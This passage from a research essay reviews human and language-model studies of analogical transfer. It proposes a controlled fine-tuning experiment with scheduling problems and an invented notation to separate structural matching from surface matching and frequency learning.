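The thresholds of 94 and 7,000 chains are unlikely to apply to large models. Gibson and colleagues changed the lower threshold by a factor of ten with a single intervention, and the upper one depends on the size of the network. It is also unclear how to count tasks in ordinary text, where a scheduling problem in a recipe and one in a factory manual could count as one task or two. The more general finding, that variety makes memorising slower and less advantageous, has better support because it holds for several kinds of task.

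The effect of model size is also hard to predict from these experiments. Minegishi and colleagues' networks solved analogies more often at widths of 128 and 256 than at 64 or 512. Deeper networks did badly at first, but succeeded after the researchers adjusted the learning rate. Poor results from larger networks can therefore be due to the training settings rather than size itself.

Minegishi and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in pretrained Gemma 2 models, using a small analogy in the prompt. Item 1 has relation a to item 2 and relation b to item 3. Item 6 has relation a to item 4 and relation b to item 7. Since item 1 corresponds to item 6, item 3 must correspond to item 7. The Dirichlet energy between corresponding items fell in the later layers, while the probability of the right answer rose. The same pattern appeared in Llama models and on a benchmark of analogies in ordinary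 language. As in the artificial task, this correlation doesn't show that the alignment produces the answer.

The Gemma model's success also depended on the notation. The 2-billion-parameter version assigned a 74% probability to the right answer, 7, when each item appeared as the letter e and a number in angle brackets. With plain numbers, the probability of 7 fell to 9%, and the model preferred 6. When the researchers kept the brackets but named the relations as in their artificial task, the model again preferred 6, and the probability of 7 was only 27%. Each figure comes from a single prompt, but the relations were the same in all three prompts. Unlike a network trained from scratch on arbitrary symbols, a pretrained model has already learned from its training text what such notation usually means.

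## An experiment that could separate the explanations

Ordinary problems with similar structure also tend to have similar wording. Psychologists have separated the two by writing materials in which each kind of similarity varies independently, and a design like this could work for language models.

### Human experiments that cross surface and structure

*Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) used the tumour puzzle that Gick and Holyoak had given their students. Each of 63 students first read one of four stories about a lightbulb with a damaged filament. In every story, several weak beams from different directions repair the filament. The beams were either lasers, which resemble the doctor's rays, or ultrasound, which resembles them less. In some stories a single strong beam would break the glass, just as strong rays would destroy healthy tissue,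 and in the others no machine could produce a strong beam. This second obstacle changes the structure, because nothing around the filament needs protecting.

| Story | Solved the puzzle without a hint, % | Solved it in total, after a hint, % |
|---|---|---|
| Laser, fragile glass | 69 | 75 |
| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 38 | 81 |
| Laser, no strong machine | 33 | 60 |
| Ultrasound, no strong machine | 13 | 47 |

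Without a hint, the type of beam and the type of obstacle mattered about equally. After the hint, the beam made no significant difference (68% for lasers, 64% for ultrasound), but the obstacle still did (78% against 54%). Apparently, surface similarity helped students think of the story, and structural similarity helped them both think of it and use it. Comparing only the first and last rows would not have shown this. Each group had only 15 or 16 students, so the individual percentages are rough.

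In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) found an even sharper contrast using 20 sets of stories. In one original story, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses. The hawk gives him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. A week after reading the originals, 36 students read new stories and wrote down any original that came to mind. The new version of the hawk story was about either an eagle and a sportsman or two countries and their computers, and its chain of causes either matched the original's or differed from it. Another 20 people rated how well one story would let them predict the other.

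| Characters and objects | Chain of causes | Originals recalled, % | Rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Same | 56 | 4.41 |
| Similar | Different | 53 | 2.70 |
| Different | Same | 12 | 4.16 |
| Different | Different | 9 | 2.58 |

Recall depended almost entirely on the characters and objects, and the ratings depended on the causes. Across the 80 story pairs, the ratings did not correlate with how often people recalled the original.

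Surface similarity can also hurt performance. Gentner and colleagues describe a 1984 study in which Ross taught students six principles of probability, each with its own story line, such as one about a drunk and his keys. Students did worse when a test problem used the story line of the wrong principle than when the story line was new.

### What language-model studies have already crossed

*ARN* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) varied the two kinds of similarity independently, without training any models. A model reads a short story and chooses which of two others has the same message, such as "no pain, no gain". GPT-4 chose correctly 94.0% of the time when only the right story resembled the original on the surface, but 29.1% of the time when only the wrong one did. People scored 98.6% and 91.4% in the same two cases.

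These model scores are out of date. In *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026), newer models scored 20 candidate stories from the same collection. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked a matching story above a non-matching one about 89% of the time, although this average includes both easy and misleading pairs.

*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest existing work to the training experiment needed here. A language model wrote 2,000 problems in probability and combinatorics. Half of the problems in each topic call for finding a quantity that stays constant, and half for counting the same things in two ways. The researchers fine-tuned five models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on one topic and method at a time. Training on the test problems' method in the other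 topic beat training on their topic with the other method in all 20 comparisons, by 10.8 points on average. In a second experiment with other topics and methods, the average lead was 14.3 points.

Problems on the same topic were more alike in wording, so similar problem statements can't explain the lead. Each set of problems served once as the method match and once as the topic match, so the average doesn't depend on one set being better training material. However, the models trained on worked solutions, and two solutions that use the same method may share stock phrases. The experiment also didn't vary the number of training problems or the format.

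In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared models at points where they had learned their training problems equally well, because a model that has learned them better will usually transfer better too. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 64 programming problems. Once the model solved about 70% of these, supervised fine-tuning had not improved its score on versions with a completely new story, whereas reinforcement learning had raised it by 14 points. But reinforcement learning had also raised the score by 12 points on problems chosen without regard to the training problems. Most of its gain may therefore have had nothing to do with shared structure, and an experiment can detect this only if it includes a condition without any match.

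### A proposed design

The proposed experiment uses schedules like those of Lin and colleagues, but with eight steps each. If no constraint is redundant, three steps can depend on one another in only five different ways, but eight steps can do so in 16,999 ways, which makes it possible to leave a match out.

Each of 360 test schedules has a partner in the training data. A four-step example shows the idea. The test schedule is to boil rice (20 minutes), chop vegetables (10), fry them (15) and serve the meal (5). Frying has to wait for the chopping, and serving has to wait for the rice and the frying. The rice is ready after 20 minutes and the vegetables after 25, so the answer is 30. The partner can be one of four kinds:

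| Kind of partner | Example | Its answer, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and surface match | The same meal, but serving takes 8 minutes | 33 |
| Structure only | Set up a projector (40), print handouts (25), staple them (30) and open the doors (2), with the same constraints as in the test schedule | 57 |
| Surface only | Fried rice: the same steps, but frying also has to wait for the rice, and serving takes 8 minutes | 43 |
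| No match | A bicycle repair with different constraints | 43 |

*IsoSci* (2026), a benchmark of science problems, sets a good standard for the structural partners. It counts two problems as isomorphic if they share no piece of knowledge and swapping each piece of knowledge in one solution for its counterpart gives the other solution. For schedules, this means different step names and durations. The partner should also keep the order of the durations, so that the same branch decides the answer.

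The remaining factor is the number of loosely related training examples, either 2 or 32 for each test schedule. Each example shares part of the test schedule's graph, such as a two-step branch that joins a shorter one, but not the whole graph or the wording. Combining the four kinds of partner with the two numbers of related examples gives eight conditions. In a ninth condition, each test schedule has two related examples and two partners, one that matches only in structure and one that matches only on the surface.

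Researchers can train each model on all nine conditions instead of training a separate model for each. They would split the test schedules into nine groups of 40 and make nine training sets. In the first set, each group gets a different condition, and in each later set the conditions move along by one group. After nine training runs, every test schedule has appeared in every condition, so easy schedules can't favour one condition. This removes a weakness of Lin and colleagues' correlations, where simple schedules probably had closer matches. The rotation also keeps every training set at 5,920 examples, with the same number of each kind. An unlucky run affects all nine conditions.

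All the partners need the same number of steps and links, about the same length, and matching answers. If 43 appeared in training only with the fried rice, a model might favour it just because it had seen it more often, so the bicycle repair in the table has the same answer. The answers to the test schedules should also be numbers to which the untrained model assigns about equal probability.

Some accidental matches are likely among so many schedules. A program should compare every training schedule with every test schedule, replace unintended close matches, and record the loose ones.

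### A notation nobody has seen

Each model trains on prose and takes the test in prose and in an invented notation. A program makes up new symbols for every run, so the model can't have met them before. One version might look like this:

```
vu%24  ke%13  ta%18+ke  os%7+ta+vu
```

The number after % is the duration, and each + marks a step that has to finish first. The constraints are the same as in the rice problem, but the labels and durations are new, so the two problems share only their relations. The two branches take 24 and 31 minutes, and the answer is 31 + 7 = 38 minutes.

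A model that fails here may be unable to read the notation, so every model should train on the same notation exercises before it trains on schedules. The exercises can use unrelated graphs and include questions about how long "ta" takes or which steps "os" waits for, but never about the total time. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) used a similar check, having models match formal rules to plain-language descriptions before testing whether they could reason with the rules.

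A model that reads single facts well can still misread a whole schedule. An eight-step schedule with eight links contains 16 facts. If a model reads each fact correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it reads the whole schedule correctly only 0.95¹⁶ = 44% of the time. If it reads each fact correctly 99% of the time, that figure rises to 85%. Researchers should therefore also ask the model, in a separate prompt, to write out each test schedule in prose. They can then report accuracy both on all the schedules and on those the model read correctly.

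### What each explanation predicts

| | Structural match | Surface match | More related examples | New notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure mapping | Helps | Little effect | Little effect once there is a close match | The structural match still helps |
| Surface matching | Little effect on its own | Helps if the constraints are the same, harms if they differ | Little effect | Neither kind of match helps |
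| Frequency learning | Little effect, since it is one example among many | Little effect | Helps | The benefit of more examples shrinks or disappears |
| Mixture | Helps most with a surface match too | Helps the model find the right partner, or misleads it | Helps most without a close match | The structural match helps less, but more after a hint |

The frequency row is based on the same assumption as in the first section, that what the model learns from many examples is tied to familiar wording. If the extra examples also help in the new notation, the model has probably learned something about the graphs.

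The ninth condition pits the partners against each other. The model has seen the fried rice, which looks like the test schedule, and the handouts, which have the same structure. Its answer to the rice problem then says a good deal about what it did:

| Answer | Likely source |
|---|---|
| 30 | The correct constraints, as in the handout schedule |
| 40 | The constraints of the fried rice, applied to the new durations |
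| 43 | The answer to the fried rice, copied |
| 57 | The answer to the handout schedule, copied |
| 50 | Adding up all the durations |
| 25 | The first chain, or the longest step plus the last one |

The model might solve the problem and answer 30 even without the handouts. To tell whether they helped, we need to check whether it gives this answer more often with the handouts than with only the fried rice.

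Earlier work suggests that such lures affect models. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) changed problems about people working together into problems about people walking together, where the number of people makes no difference to the distance. In 52.8% of the wrong answers, the models used the number of people anyway. In an example from *From Harm to Help* (2025), a model had seen a solved problem about the digits 1 to 8. It copied the method into a question about divisibility by 22 that used the same digits, where the method didn't work.

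A model that has fully mastered longest paths doesn't need a partner, so it would score high in all nine conditions and both formats. That would be good evidence of a shared procedure, but it wouldn't show what kind of training produced it. A pilot study should therefore find schedules that the model solves about 60% of the time without a partner.

Holyoak and Koh's results also suggest giving each test schedule twice, with and without a hint that names the partner, such as "this works like the schedule about the handouts". If the model has stored the right partner but doesn't retrieve it, the hint should help. *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) offers a prompt for testing recognition separately, in which the model chooses which of ten problems needs the same method as a given one, whatever the wording.

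The hint shouldn't include the partner's full text, because models may use examples in a prompt differently from examples in training. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) describes tests of whether a learner follows a rule based on the one feature that matters or relies on overall similarity. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) adapted one of these tests to small transformers. The transformers followed the rule when they had learned the examples in training, but relied on overall similarity when the examples were in the prompt.

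### Analysis

The main analysis predicts whether a model solves each test schedule:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁S + b₂W + b₃N + b₄F + interactions + schedule + run

p is the probability of a right answer. S, W, N and F are each 0 or 1 and stand for a structural match, a surface match in wording, many related examples and the new format, respectively. The last two terms allow for schedules that are hard in every condition and for training runs that went badly. The ninth condition needs a separate analysis, which counts the answers of each kind.

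The interaction between S and F matters most because it shows whether the benefit of a structural match carries over to the new notation. Suppose a structural match raises accuracy from 60% to 70% in prose and from 40% to 50% in the notation. On the formula's log-odds scale, these gains are 0.44 and 0.41, so nearly all of the benefit carries over even though the notation is harder. If accuracy in the notation stayed at 40%, the benefit would be limited to prose. Researchers should also report the results in percentage points, since a gain from 90% to 93.3% is also 0.44 on the log-odds scale.

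Researchers should publish their definitions of a match, similarity cut-offs and training length before they see any test results, whereas Lin and colleagues chose their best settings afterwards. Using five random seeds for each of the nine training sets would make 45 runs and show how much the effects vary between runs. Researchers should also check, as Zhang and colleagues did, that the models learned the different kinds of partner equally well.

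If the structural match helps in both formats, activation patching can test whether the formats share a step of the procedure. In the notation above, the branch through "ke" and "ta" is slower, and the answer is 38. The researcher takes a prose schedule with the same constraints in which the other branch is slower, and copies the activations that represent which branch is slower from the prose run into the notation run. If both formats use this comparison in the same way, the model should follow "vu" and answer 24 + 7 = 31. As long as 31 appears nowhere in the prose problem, the patch can't have copied that answer directly.

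### How many schedules

Suppose that researchers want to distinguish an accuracy of 60% from one of 70%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With independent test items, each condition needs

n = [1.96 √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 356,

where 0.65 is the average of the two accuracies. The 360 schedules in the proposal are just enough.

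The rotation reduces the number of schedules needed, because the same schedules appear in both conditions and only those whose result changes are informative. If the model solves 15% of the schedules only with the structural match and 5% only without it, about 155 schedules are enough. The reduction is larger when the two results agree more often.

Detecting an interaction takes more data. Researchers would need about 712 independent results in each of the four comparison groups to detect that a structural match helps by 10 points more in prose than in the notation. The proposal gets these results by combining conditions, since four of the eight main conditions include a structural match. Repeating the training with new seeds makes each estimate steadier but doesn't add new schedules, so 100 schedules with five seeds each are not equivalent to 500 schedules.

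### Which model to train

Training a small model from scratch gives the most control, because researchers choose every example. *Facts in Stats* (2025) used artificial text to vary the diversity of the training data and the structure of the context separately, with little compute. But a small model may rely on surface features just because it has seen too little text.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) provide good evidence for this worry in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They trained 12 versions of the language model RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, then fine-tuned each on sentences in which a grammatical feature always occurred with a surface feature. For example, the main verb might end in "-ing" only in sentences that contained the word "the". They then tested the models on sentences in which only one of the two features was present. Models with little training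 could recognise the grammatical features in control tasks, but relied strongly on the surface features when either could be used. Only the public version of RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion words, favoured grammar with some regularity. A surface effect in a small model is therefore weak evidence that a large model would show the same effect.

A pretrained model with public training text, such as Olmo 2, is a reasonable compromise. Researchers can search the text for schedules, count common durations and remove test items that already appear there. Schedules with the same graph as a test item are much harder to find, because they may share no words with it. The model may also have learned the procedure before the experiment began. *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?* (2020) raises this problem for grammar, where a model may use a rule from its earlier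 training rather than form a new one from the examples. The rotation keeps such knowledge from favouring one condition, but it can't show where the knowledge came from.

The strongest models are closed, so experiments on them are the least controlled. Outside researchers can't count what is in the training text or patch the model's internal activity, and they can add partners to the training data only if the company offers fine-tuning. They can still invent a notation, check that the model can read it, and look for answers like 40 and 43. The schedules would have to be much larger for these models to make any errors.

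The main experiment should probably use a model whose training text is public. Training a smaller version from scratch could then show whether the structural effect appears without any earlier exposure to schedules. A behavioural test on a closed model could show whether the same lures still work on stronger systems.
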